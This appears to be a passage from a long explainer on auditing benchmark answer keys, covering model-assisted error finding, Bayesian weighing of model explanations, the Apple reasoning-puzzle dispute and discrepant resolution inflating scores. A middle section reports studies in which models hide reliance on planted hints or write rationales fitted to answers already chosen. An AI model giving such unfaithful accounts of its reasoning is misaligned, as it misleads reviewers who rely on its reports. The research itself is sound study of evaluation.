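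Truong and colleagues also tested their other procedure, in which a language model reviews the questions before the experts do. On the first 100 GSM8K questions, OpenAI's o1 identified invalid ones with 98% precision. Nearly all the faults in that sample were grading faults, which are far easier to recognize than a wrong answer to a hard problem.

### An agent that inspects each task

An AI agent can look for faults in a benchmark by reading its files, even if no model has failed the task. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Auto Benchmark Audit. One agent downloads the benchmark and lists each task's files in a standard format. A second agent reads the instructions, the tests or answer key, and the setup of the computer environment. It reports any fault with a severity rating, the file containing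 the evidence, an explanation and a suggested fix. One kind of fault is an instruction to use a program that the environment lacks.

The researchers ran the system on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, using Claude Opus 4.7. It reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks, with rates ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment. People reviewed 56 of the major findings and fully confirmed 41 (73%) and at least partly confirmed 51 (91%). The true rate of major faults could therefore be well below 25.7%, unless the system missed enough faults to make up the difference.

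Records of earlier attempts at a task appear to make the audit more reliable. For SWE-bench Verified, the system could also read what coding agents had done and the test results. Reviewers fully confirmed 23 of the 25 major findings they sampled from that benchmark. The system also flagged the pyreverse and SymPy problems that OpenAI had singled out, without having read OpenAI's account.

To measure how much the system misses, the researchers used Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of tasks for agents that work through a command line. Its maintainers had independently proposed fixes for 21 faults. The system fully identified 14 of them and at least partly identified 17. It doesn't need a model to fail first, so it can also find tests that accept wrong answers.

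### Sending reviewers to the likeliest errors first

In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could find errors in the reference answers of two benchmarks. FOLIO and MALLS test whether models can translate English into first-order logic, a notation that lets software work out what follows from a set of statements. Two reviewers trained in logic first checked 275 items from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS by hand, without seeing the outputs of the models to be tested. They found wrong reference formulas in 42.5% of the FOLIO items and 42% of the MALLS items.

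One MALLS sentence describes a vacation as relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities. The reference formula reverses the condition, requiring every relaxing vacation to include both. A model that translated the sentence correctly would be marked wrong. Some FOLIO items are stories of about six sentences, and one bad sentence makes the entire formula wrong. If each faulty item contains a single bad sentence, only about 18% of FOLIO's sentences are wrong.

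In the method that worked best, a model reads the English text, the meanings of the logical symbols and the reference formula. It answers "yes" if it judges the formula correct, "no" if it judges it wrong and "?" if it is unsure or the text is ambiguous. For a "no" or a "?", it also writes a new formula, which replaces the old one. A human reviewer then checks the "?" items, the "no" items and the "yes" items, in that order.

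With Google's Gemma 4 31B as the model, a simulated reviewer had to check about 20% of the FOLIO items and about 5% of the MALLS items to get 90% of the formulas in each dataset correct. Without the model's help, a reviewer working in random order would have had to check 76% of either dataset. The researchers assumed that the simulated reviewer never made a mistake, but the two real reviewers had initially disagreed about whether the reference formula was correct in 9.1% of the FOLIO items and 7% of the MALLS items.

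The models were better at finding wrong formulas than at replacing them. Averaged over three models and three datasets, 93% of the formulas were correct after a "yes", but only 51% after a "no" and 28% after a "?". These figures count the replacements, including those for formulas that were already correct. A maintainer who accepted every replacement would leave about half of the "no" items wrong.

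The method depends on the model rarely objecting to a correct formula. Gemma objected to only about 3% of the correct FOLIO formulas. If it also caught 90% of the wrong ones, about 96% of its objections would be right in a dataset where 42.5% of the formulas are wrong, but only about 61% would be right in a dataset where 5% are wrong. Brunello and colleagues therefore advise anyone who uses a new model or dataset to measure the false alarm rate on a small sample first.

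## How much evidence is an explanation?

When a model with 90% accuracy disagrees with a yes/no answer key in which 5% of the labels are wrong, the label is wrong only 32% of the time. That figure reflects only the disagreement. A convincing explanation from the model is further evidence against the label only if such explanations are more common when the label is wrong than when it is right.

Bayes' theorem gives the size of the effect. It is simplest to state in odds, meaning the number of disputes in which the label is wrong divided by the number in which it is right:

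odds after reading = odds before reading × P(convincing | label wrong) / P(convincing | label right)

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. If it equals 1, the explanation changes nothing, however good it sounds.

Suppose the model answers 10,000 questions and its answer differs from the label on 1,400 of them. The label is wrong in 450 of these cases and right in 950. The model's explanation convinces the reviewer in 90% of the cases where the label is wrong and 60% of those where it is right. The reviewer then finds 405 + 570 = 975 explanations convincing, but the label is wrong in only 405 of those cases, or 41.5%, so changing it every time the reviewer is convinced would introduce more errors than it fixes.

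Now suppose each explanation contains a check the reviewer can run, such as putting the answer back into an equation. If the check passes in 90% of the disputes where the label is wrong but only 2% of those where it is right, a pass raises the probability of a wrong label to 95.5%.

| What the reviewer knows | Disputes with a wrong label | Disputes with a right label | Probability that the label is wrong |
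|---|---|---|---|
| Only that model and key disagree | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| The explanation is convincing | 405 | 570 | 41.5% |
| The explanation is unconvincing | 45 | 380 | 11% |
| The check passes | 405 | 19 | 95.5% |
| The check fails | 45 | 931 | 5% |

The 90%, 60% and 2% are invented, but the example shows that the reviewer mainly needs to know how often the model can make a good case for a wrong answer. If the model were convincing in every dispute where the label was wrong, the 41.5% would rise only to 44%. If it were convincing in 30% instead of 60% of the disputes where the label was right, the figure would rise to 59%.

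### Models can give reasons for every label

Two studies of the same 500 sentence pairs suggest that models can do this very often. In VariErr, a dataset by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, four annotators explained their labels and later judged the explanations. On average, they gave reasons for 1.76 of the three possible labels per pair. They wrote these reasons while labelling, which *From Ground Truth to Measurement* contrasts with rationalizing a label afterwards. Even so, they later rejected 221 of their own 1,933 explanations, and 129 of their 878 labels lost the support of everyone who had chosen them.

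Some of the rejected explanations were plainly bad. In one pair, the first sentence says that "they" made little effort to convert people in Asia to Christianity despite the Jesuit presence, and the second says that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. One annotator marked the second sentence as following from the first and explained that both "suggest that the speaker does not understand", although neither mentions a speaker. All four annotators rejected this explanation, including the one who had written it.

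Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, gave the same pairs to four language models, a small and a large version each of Llama and Qwen. For each of the three labels, they asked the model to list every distinct reason why the label was correct, and told it to decline if it wished when it thought the label was false. Three of the models explained all three labels for essentially every pair, while the smaller Qwen explained an average of 2.87 labels per pair.

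The comparison with 1.76 is not quite fair, because the annotators explained only the labels they had chosen, whereas the prompt asked the models about every label. But the models could decline and hardly ever did. The annotators later judged only about half of the labels that the models explained to be valid. Since the models explained valid and invalid labels alike, the existence of an explanation had a likelihood ratio of about 1.

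### Scoring an explanation alone or beside its rivals

A reviewer would also consider how good the explanation is. Zuo and colleagues had each model score its own explanations from 0 to 1 according to how well they supported their labels. The model saw either one explanation at a time, all of its own explanations for the pair together, or the explanations of all four models (about 42 per pair). The table gives the average scores.

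| Model | One explanation alone | Beside the model's other explanations | Beside all four models' explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Llama 70B | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Every model scored explanations highest when it saw them alone. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence when there are no alternatives. A reviewer settling a dispute over an answer key is often in the same position, because the key usually comes without an explanation to compare with the model's.

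All four models gave explanations lower scores when they saw all the rival explanations together instead of one at a time, but only Llama 70B got better at finding errors. To test accuracy, the researchers ranked the annotators' labels by how badly a model had scored the explanations for them, then counted the errors among the worst 100. They counted a label as an error if the annotators who gave it later rejected it. A random ranking would put about 15 errors in the worst 100. Seeing the rival explanations raised Llama 70B's count from 24 to 31. The count fell from 26 to 22 for Qwen 72B, from 21 to 14 for Llama 8B and from 19 to 17 for Qwen 7B.

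GPT-4 did better in the original VariErr study, where it scored the reasons that people had written. The 100 labels it rated worst included 46 errors, compared with 47 when labels were ranked by the other annotators' approvals. But over the whole ranking, GPT-4 scored 31.3 on average precision, a measure that rewards placing errors near the top, while the approvals scored 46.5 and a random ranking scored 14.7. Counting how many of the four annotators had chosen each label scored 40.8, so that count was better evidence than GPT-4's opinion of their reasons.

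#### What the validation threshold achieved

Zuo and colleagues set a threshold to turn the scores into decisions. A label is kept if at least one of its explanations scores above the threshold; otherwise it counts as an error. The best threshold depended on the model and on whether it was shown rival explanations. For Llama 8B, it was 0.8 without rivals and 0.2 with them.

The researchers chose these values by comparing the surviving labels with those that the VariErr annotators had stood by and with the choices of 100 crowd workers per pair. Someone auditing a new dataset would have no such human labels, so they would have to guess the threshold or first pay people to label a sample.

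Even with thresholds chosen this way, the models usually kept more labels than the annotators did. The annotators stood by an average of 1.50 labels per pair, while the models kept between 2.15 and 2.99 in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and setting. The exception was Qwen 7B when shown all the rival explanations, which kept 1.49. But its ranking of errors was close to random, so it probably discarded about the right number of labels without picking the right ones.

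These counts put a rough upper limit on how much evidence a passing score provides. When Llama 70B could see all the rivals, it kept 2.33 labels per pair. Even if those included all 1.50 that the annotators had stood by, it also kept 0.83 of the 1.50 that they hadn't, or 55%. The likelihood ratio of a passing score was therefore at most 1/0.55, or 1.8, which is close to the 1.5 in the invented example. The true figure could be higher if some of the labels that the annotators didn't stand by are defensible.

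Zuo and colleagues removed the labels that the models had rejected from the annotators' original data and trained two small classifiers on the rest. This filtering made the classifiers better at predicting which labels crowd workers would choose for other pairs, but usually slightly worse at predicting what proportion would choose each label. Removing the errors that the annotators themselves had identified made both predictions worse, which is odd if those labels really were errors. Crowd workers may make some of the same mistakes, so a classifier that has learned those mistakes predicts the crowd better.

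A maintainer could also skip the explanations and act on the disagreement alone. In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) include an item and its recorded label among the examples in a model's prompt, then ask the model to label the same item. If the model doesn't repeat the recorded label, their method adopts the model's answer. They designed it for subjective tasks such as recognizing emotions, and report that human evaluations supported the corrections. Without explanations, the maintainer can't be misled by one, but also has no stated reason for a correction to check.

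### Which explanations can a reviewer check?

An explanation has a high likelihood ratio when it includes a step that would probably fail if the label were right. The table lists six kinds of explanation, roughly in order of how much the reviewer has to take on trust.

| Kind of explanation | How the reviewer can check it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Run the proof through the checking program | The formal statement may not match the question |
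| Calculation | Redo it by hand or with separately written code | The calculation may answer a different question |
| Counterexample | Test it against every condition in the question | It may refute the key without supporting the model's answer |
| Quotation from a source | Find the passage and read what surrounds it | The passage may be out of context, or the source mistaken |
| Appeal to expertise | Ask a specialist who has not seen the model's argument | Specialists may disagree |
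| Interpretation of the question | Ask several people how they read it, without showing them either answer | More than one reading may be defensible |

A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before, so good writing can't hide a gap. But it doesn't check whether the theorem matches the question, so a person still has to compare the two. Calculations also have to be compared with the question, as the misstated FrontierMath problem showed.

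Many explanations combine several of these kinds, and the conclusion is only as reliable as the weakest step it depends on. The SVAMP question about cookies gives the number of bags as 14, so quoting the question settles the dispute. Redoing the arithmetic wouldn't help with the GSM8K question about cows, because the dispute is about how many stalls there are.

The reviewer also has to run the check. A model's statement that it has tested its answer with code is only another claim until someone sees the code and its output. A reviewer who runs out of time ends up judging how convincing the explanation sounds.

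### Does it matter how the model reached its answer?

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, since a fluent, persuasive explanation may leave out what influenced the answer.

Researchers can test faithfulness by putting a hint in the prompt, checking whether the model's answer follows it, and looking for any mention of the hint in the written reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, acknowledge relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. The problem also arises without planted hints. According to *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), another 2025 experiment used realistic prompts and found that models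 lean towards "yes" or "no" and then justify their answers with arguments that contradict one another.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning that models wrote when they answered the same question twice. When the two answers were opposite, the reasoning was still 96% as similar as when the answers matched, and usually only the final step changed. GPT-4o was the exception. If nearly the same argument can precede either answer, a reviewer who finds most of it sound learns little about which answer is right.

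Other evidence is more favorable. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews work suggesting that models tend to reason faithfully when they need the written steps to reach the answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, on average, a model's explanation helps other models predict how it will behave. But about 7% of explanations from leading models, and about 15% from two small ones, misled every model that tried to use them.

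A reviewer can settle a dispute over a label without knowing how the model reached its answer, so these disputes are easier to settle than these results suggest. If a model remembers that the answer is 14 and invents a calculation afterwards, the calculation is unfaithful, but anyone can still check it against the question. Faithfully reporting a mistaken calculation doesn't make the answer correct. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent relationship, across datasets and models, between how unfaithful a model's reasoning was and whether its answer was correct.

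*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) suggests how checking can expose an explanation that a model wrote to fit an answer it had already chosen. On some tasks, the researchers could read a model's answer from its internal activity before it wrote any reasoning. They could also push the model towards a wrong answer by altering that activity. The model's reasoning then either contained false premises or drew a conclusion that didn't follow from true ones. A reader can find both faults by checking each premise and inference, without knowing anything about the model's internal activity.

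Faithfulness does matter when accepting the explanation requires trusting the model, for example when the model appeals to its knowledge of a field. It also matters when deciding whether the model deserves credit. GPT-5.2's code for the Django task was correct, but its reasoning suggested that it had relied on memory, so the pass was weak evidence that it could solve new problems. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) similarly argues that a plausible rationale shows that a model can write rationales but doesn't show what drove its decision.

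Hidden influences can also change the starting probability. If a user tells the model that the key looks wrong, the model may disagree with the key because of that remark without mentioning it in its explanation. The disagreement is then weaker evidence than the 32% implies, though a check that passes still counts as evidence.

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, a paper from Apple and a reply co-written with Claude set off a public argument about whether a grader had failed models unfairly. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle, making each one steadily larger. A program simulated a model's moves and passed the answer only if every move was legal and the last one completed the puzzle. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to almost zero. The researchers concluded that current approaches may face fundamental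 barriers to general reasoning.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argued, in reply to Apple's paper, that the failures mostly reflected the design of the experiment. Alex Lawsen credited Claude Opus with most of the writing and would have listed it as first author, but the preprint server's policy did not allow that. The reply's best argument came from Lawsen, who had noticed the most important mistake in Apple's paper himself.

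#### The objection that held

That mistake was in River Crossing, a puzzle in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. For puzzles with more than three pairs, Apple used a boat that holds three people. Lawsen pointed out that this boat can't get six or more pairs across, so no list of moves could have passed for puzzles of that size.

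*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) confirms this with a general rule. If *N* is the number of pairs and *k* the number of people the boat can hold, the puzzle has a solution only if *k* is at least 4 or *N* is at most 2*k* − 1. With a boat for three, the limit is five pairs. A reader can test the rule on six pairs with a short program that searches for a legal route from start to finish. The 12 people and the boat can each be on either bank, so the program has at most 2¹³ = 8,192 arrangements to search.

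In a revised version, Apple's researchers dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs. They wrote that these puzzles need a larger boat, which changes the problem. They also wrote that their conclusion still stood because most models already failed with three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves.

The objection justified removing the impossible puzzles, but it did not justify counting the models' failures on them as successes. Lawsen wrote that models had scored zero for correctly recognizing that the puzzles were unsolvable, but gave no example of a model recognizing this.

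Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable puzzles. It had little trouble with two or three pairs in a boat for two, or with as many as 100 pairs in a boat for four. It struggled with four pairs in a boat for three, and struggled more with five pairs. The early failures that Shojaee and colleagues relied on therefore held for the models they had tested, but not for reasoning models in general.

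#### The reply's own errors

Lawsen's argument about the Tower of Hanoi was much weaker. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *N* disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. In the first version of the reply, Lawsen argued that models ran out of space for the solution. This assumed that they write out the full list of moves again at every step, so the output's length would grow with the square of the number of moves. Readers objected that models don't do this.

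In the revised reply, Lawsen assumed ten tokens (the word fragments in which models write) per move and counted the final list only once. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, which is 4% of the 64,000 that Apple allowed. By this formula, models would run out of space at 12 or 13 disks, but most had collapsed before nine. The corrected calculation therefore contradicted the original argument. Lawsen kept the conclusion but gave a new reason, that models choose to stop early.

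Some evidence supports the new reason. In *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, Lawrence Chan describes rerunning part of Apple's experiment. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list of moves without working through them.

But this doesn't explain why the models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues kept each answer short by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around eight disks.

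Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy from a small number of trials. This showed that the models knew the algorithm, but the dispute was about whether models could carry it out. Apple's researchers had found that they couldn't, even when the prompt included the algorithm.

Lawsen later said he had meant the reply as a joke, and The Decoder reports that he described it as full of errors. Many readers had taken it seriously, including Shin (2025), who presented it to a machine learning journal club as genuine research and later had to post a correction. In a post quoted in *Bluesky Thread* (2025), Lawsen recalled a researcher telling him that reviewers regularly see conference submissions of about the same quality. The reply's objection to River Crossing was still correct, and a reader could have confirmed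 it without knowing the paper was a joke.

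## Why does re-reading only the disagreements inflate the score?

Re-examining only the disagreements between a model and a benchmark's answer key can leave the model's score too high, even if the adjudicator settles every dispute correctly. The model and the key sometimes make the same mistake, and because they agree, nobody reviews it. When the maintainers recalculate the score, the model gains a point for every wrong label it exposed but loses none for the mistakes it shares with the key. Medical statisticians call this procedure *discrepant resolution*, or discrepant analysis, and identified its flaw in the 1990s.

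### Retesting patients when two tests disagree

Medical researchers adopted the method because an imperfect reference test can make a good new test look bad. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, cite a hypothetical test that detects 98% of cases but appears to detect only 67.1%. The problem was pressing for chlamydia, where laboratories were comparing new tests that amplify the bacterium's DNA with the older method of growing it in a cell culture. Culture misses some infections, and when the DNA test detects one of these, its correct result counts as a false alarm.

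Researchers therefore ran a further test on patients whose two results differed, and reclassified a patient if that test contradicted the culture. The practice was already widespread when *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (Hadgu, 1996) pointed out its flaws.

The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the United States, later advised manufacturers against it. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an invented example that shows why. In it, 220 people take both a new test and an older, imperfect one, and a reference standard (the best available method) establishes who has the condition.

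| New test | Older test | People | With the condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The two tests agree on 211 of the 220 people, or 95.9%, but both are wrong about seven of those 211. The new test is right in eight of the nine disagreements. Discrepant resolution changes the older test's result in those eight cases, which raises the agreement to 219 of 220, or 99.5%, but it still counts the seven shared errors as correct. The new test is actually right about 212 people, or 96.4%, so the original figure was about half a percentage point too low and the resolved figure is about three points too high.

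The distortion is larger for missed cases. The new test missed seven of the 51 people who had the condition, but the revised results show one miss among 46.

Re-reading only the disagreements can turn some of them into agreements but never the reverse, so the recalculated score cannot fall. As the FDA points out, it would rise even if someone settled the disagreements by flipping a coin.

The guidance is not binding, but it strongly advises manufacturers not to recompute accuracy, or even agreement, from resolved results. They may publish the retests if they leave the original table unchanged. To estimate accuracy, they have to apply a reference standard to at least some of the people on whom the two tests agreed. Repeating the new test on the disputed samples doesn't help, and a second imperfect test adds little. If they have to construct a reference standard, they should do so independently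 of the new test's results, ideally before collecting any samples.

Some manufacturers' studies follow this advice. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, which assesses a test for infections in joint fluid, reports the findings of additional tests on discordant samples but bases the panel's performance figures on the original results.

#### The case for the method

Defenders of discrepant resolution replied that the uncorrected figures are biased too, and often more so. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* compared discrepant resolution with using culture alone, under conditions typical of chlamydia testing. For *specificity*, the share of uninfected people who test negative, discrepant resolution had a small bias, generally smaller than that of culture alone. The defence was weaker for *sensitivity*, the share of infected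 people who test positive, because the accuracy of that estimate depended critically on whether culture ever gives a false positive.

An invented example shows how much a few false positives can matter. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 people are infected. The DNA test detects 45 of them, a sensitivity of 90%. Culture detects 36 of those 45 and four others, and both tests miss one person. Laboratories often retested only people with a positive DNA test and a negative culture. This would confirm the nine extra infections, giving an estimated sensitivity of 45 out of 49, or 92%, close to the true 90%. But suppose culture also gives false positives for five of the 950 uninfected people. Nobody retests those five, so they count as infections the DNA test missed, and the estimate drops to 45 out of 54, or 83%.

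The resolved figures are always at least as high as the original ones, but Hawkins and colleagues found that neither is consistently closer to the truth.

### The same arithmetic on a benchmark

Suppose that a model answers 1,000 yes/no questions, with these results:

| | Key right | Key wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 810 | 40 |
| Model wrong | 130 | 20 |

The model is marked correct whenever it agrees with the key, including on the 20 questions where both are wrong. The rest of its score depends on how the maintainers handle the 170 disagreements.

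| Method of scoring | Passes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original key | 810 + 20 | 83% |
| Correct answers only (the true score) | 810 + 40 | 85% |
| Perfect resolution of the disagreements | 810 + 20 + 40 | 87% |
| Resolution with 26 wrongful overturns | 810 + 20 + 40 + 26 | 89.6% |
| A coin flip for each disagreement | 810 + 20 + 85, on average | 91.5% |

The original score is two points too low because 40 correct answers were marked wrong and 20 wrong answers were marked correct. A perfect adjudicator restores the 40 but leaves the 20 false passes in place because they aren't re-read, so the new score is two points too high. If the adjudicator also accepts a wrong rationale in 26 of the 130 disagreements where the key was right, the score is 4.6 points too high.

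The coin flip gives the highest score because it settles half of the disagreements in the model's favor, although the model is right in fewer than a quarter of them. A large rise in the score after a review may therefore mean that the answer key was bad or that the adjudicator was careless.

Whether a perfect resolution improves on the original score depends on how many of the key's mistakes the model shares. The resolved score is too high by the number of shared mistakes, while the original score is off by the difference between that number and the number of wrong labels the model exposed. Resolution is therefore more accurate only if the model exposes more than twice as many wrong labels as it shares. Here it exposed 40 and shared 20, so the two scores are equally far from the truth. If it had exposed 55 of the key's 60 errors and shared five, the original score would have been five points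 too low and the resolved score only half a point too high.

This is the defenders' argument applied to benchmarks, and it is reasonable for a strong model that rarely repeats the answer key's mistakes. But the maintainers can't tell from the disagreements whether they have such a model, because any mistakes it shares with the key are among the agreements.

### Checking a sample of the agreements

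The maintainers can estimate the number of shared mistakes by having the adjudicator also check a random sample of the agreements. In the example, the model and the key agree on 830 questions. If the adjudicator checks half of them, about 10 of the 415 will be shared mistakes, which suggests 20 in all. Subtracting those 20 from the 870 passes leaves 850, the true score of 85%.

A smaller sample gives a rougher estimate. Among 150 agreements, the adjudicator would expect to find three or four shared mistakes. If there were four, the full set could plausibly contain between about eight and about 52, which would put the true score between 82% and 86%. That is enough to show that 87% is too high. To estimate the score to within about one point either way, the adjudicator would have to check about 360 agreements. With the 170 disagreements, that makes 530 questions, a little over half of the benchmark.

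The agreements can contain mistakes even if a sample of them has none. If 2% of the agreements were wrong, a sample of 150 would still contain no mistakes about 5% of the time, since 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. Finding none in 150 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than about 2%. Among 830 agreements, that could be up to 17 shared mistakes, or 1.7 points on the score. The upper limit is roughly three divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 1% takes a sample of 300 agreements with no mistakes.

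Hawkins and colleagues worked out the statistics of such samples for medical tests. In their hypothetical study, 3,000 patients take a new test and an imperfect reference test, and 200 patients from each of the four combinations of results then take a perfect but expensive test. The new test's estimated sensitivity is 95.6%, compared with 90% when the imperfect reference test is treated as correct. The 95.6% estimate requires 800 of the expensive tests, while choosing patients regardless of their first two results would require about 1,450 for the same precision.

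Sampling the agreements corrects for shared mistakes but not for wrongly overturned verdicts. If the adjudicator had accepted the 26 wrong rationales, subtracting the 20 shared mistakes would still leave a score of 87.6%. The adjudicator can also misjudge the sampled agreements. Wrongly rejecting 1% of sound answers would add about eight nonexistent mistakes to the estimate for the 830 agreements and lower the score by 0.8 points.

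### How GPT-4 rose and DeBERTa fell

Nahum and colleagues re-scored nine models using a form of discrepant resolution. Experts had reviewed the 182 of 640 labels that the combined answer of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 contradicted, and had changed 84 of them. They did not check the other 458.

The researchers ranked the models by ROC AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen consistent text higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. The table shows six of the nine models. DeBERTa-v3 is a small language model that the researchers trained on other items from the same four datasets. The "NLI model" is a version of DeBERTa-v3 that had already learned from other data to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

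| Model | Rank, old to new | ROC AUC, old to new | Accuracy, old to new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 to 1 | 0.81 to 0.93 | 73% to 83% |
| NLI model | 1 to 2 | 0.93 to 0.91 | 87% to 87% |
| PaLM 2 | 6 to 3 | 0.81 to 0.91 | 71% to 81% |
| GPT-4o | 4 to 4 | 0.81 to 0.91 | 74% to 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 to 5 | 0.81 to 0.91 | 70% to 79% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 2 to 8 | 0.84 to 0.80 | 76% to 73% |

The method favored GPT-4 and PaLM 2. All 84 changes made a label match their combined answer, and no label could change away from that answer. These two models also climbed furthest, although they and the two versions of GPT-4o had started so close together that tiny differences decided their order.

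But most of the rise in the language models' scores is probably real. GPT-4o wasn't used to choose which labels the experts checked, yet its accuracy rose by nine percentage points, compared with ten for GPT-4. When a label changes, a model gains one correct answer if it had chosen the new label and loses one if it had chosen the old. The rises therefore imply that GPT-4 had given the corrected answer on about 74 of the 84 items and GPT-4o on about 71.

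The unchecked labels would also need a very high error rate to cancel the rise. The combined answer of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 agreed with 458 labels before the review (72%) and 542 after it (85%), so 84 of the 458 unchecked labels, or 18%, would have to be wrong. If 5% were wrong, the true accuracy would be about 81%, and the gain would be roughly nine points instead of 13.

DeBERTa's fall has a different cause. Its accuracy dropped by three points, which implies that it had given the old, wrong label on about 52 of the 84 items. Nahum and colleagues suggest that it learned from flawed training labels to call too few texts consistent. On the items whose labels changed, the experts judged 58% of the texts consistent, but DeBERTa called only 36% consistent, almost the same as the share labeled consistent among the other items (36%). In the original ranking, DeBERTa got credit for repeating the annotators'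 mistakes. The review found these wrongly credited answers because GPT-4 and PaLM 2 had disagreed with the labels.

Any mistakes that GPT-4 and PaLM 2 shared with the labels remained hidden, but they are unlikely to explain why GPT-4 overtook DeBERTa. GPT-4 now leads by ten points of accuracy, or 64 items. Even if GPT-4 had missed every hidden error and DeBERTa had caught every one, it would take 32 wrong labels among the 458 unchecked ones to erase that lead. If DeBERTa had caught only half, it would take 64, or 14%. DeBERTa is unlikely to have caught most of them, since it tended to repeat the annotators' mistakes.

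GPT-4's first place is much less secure. It leads the NLI model by only 0.02 in ROC AUC, and a modest number of shared mistakes could reverse that. The NLI model had higher accuracy before the corrections and still does after them, at 87% to GPT-4's 83%. Checking a random sample of the 458 agreements would have shown how reliable the new ranking is.

### When developers re-mark tests that their own models fail

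A developer who reviews a benchmark has a motive to read the failures more closely than the passes, because overturning a failure raises the model's score and finding a false pass lowers it. Even an honest reviewer who searches the failures for bad questions will find some, and may have no reason to check the passes.

The harm is greatest when a developer compares its model's new score with a rival's old one. Suppose two models both produce the results in the 1,000-question example, so each scores 83%. If one developer resolves its own model's disagreements perfectly and announces 87%, its four-point lead comes entirely from the re-marking.

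*Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), which introduced Google's Med-Gemini family of medical models, avoided most of this inflation. Google asked primary care physicians in the United States to relabel all of MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, instead of only the questions that Med-Gemini had failed. The physicians could therefore find wrong labels on questions that the model had passed. They found that 3.8% of the questions (about 48) lacked necessary information, such as a figure, and that 2.9% (about 37) probably had a wrong label. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, covered only problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved.

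A developer that relabels everything must still choose which benchmarks to review, how many physicians must agree before a label counts as wrong, and whether to keep doubtful questions. These choices affect the score. Dropping questions, for example, can raise it if the model fails them more often than the rest. The FDA similarly warns that when a medical test sometimes gives unclear results, leaving them out will probably bias the estimate of its performance. As one option, it suggests calculating performance twice, counting the unclear results first as positive and then as negative. A developer could likewise count the 48 incomplete MedQA questions first as failures and then as passes. The two scores would differ by 3.8 points, which would show readers how much the result depends on how those questions are counted.

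#### What a review of passes can find

Passes deserve the same attention as disagreements. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined patches (models' changes to the code) that had passed SWE-bench's tests and found two ways that incorrect patches can pass.

SWE-bench doesn't run test files that the developers' fix left unchanged, so a patch can break a feature those files cover and still count as a success. The researchers found that this alone leads to a significant overestimate of performance. Running the project's other tests would expose many of these false passes without anyone reading the code.

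Some wrong patches also pass because no existing test covers the behavior they get wrong. To find them, the researchers built PatchDiff, a tool that compares a model's patch with the developers' fix and generates tests on which the two behave differently. Such a difference doesn't prove that the patch is wrong, since the problem description may allow more than one behavior, so someone still has to judge the behavior that the test exposes. If it is wrong, maintainers can add the test to the benchmark to catch the same mistake in later models' patches.

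PatchDiff in effect gives maintainers a way to dispute passes. A maintainer who used it and also reviewed failures would correct the score in both directions. The downward corrections may be large, given how many weak tests OpenAI's engineers found in SWE-Bench Pro.

### Re-scoring every model

Developers and maintainers can reply that an error in the answer key is an error no matter who found it or why. If they correct the key on good evidence and re-score every model against the new version, no model gets an advantage the others don't. Epoch AI did this with FrontierMath, after a review of the full set of problems.

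The reply justifies correcting the key, and re-scoring every model avoids comparing one model's new score with another's old one. But the comparison is still unfair if the maintainers looked for errors only where one model disagreed with the key.

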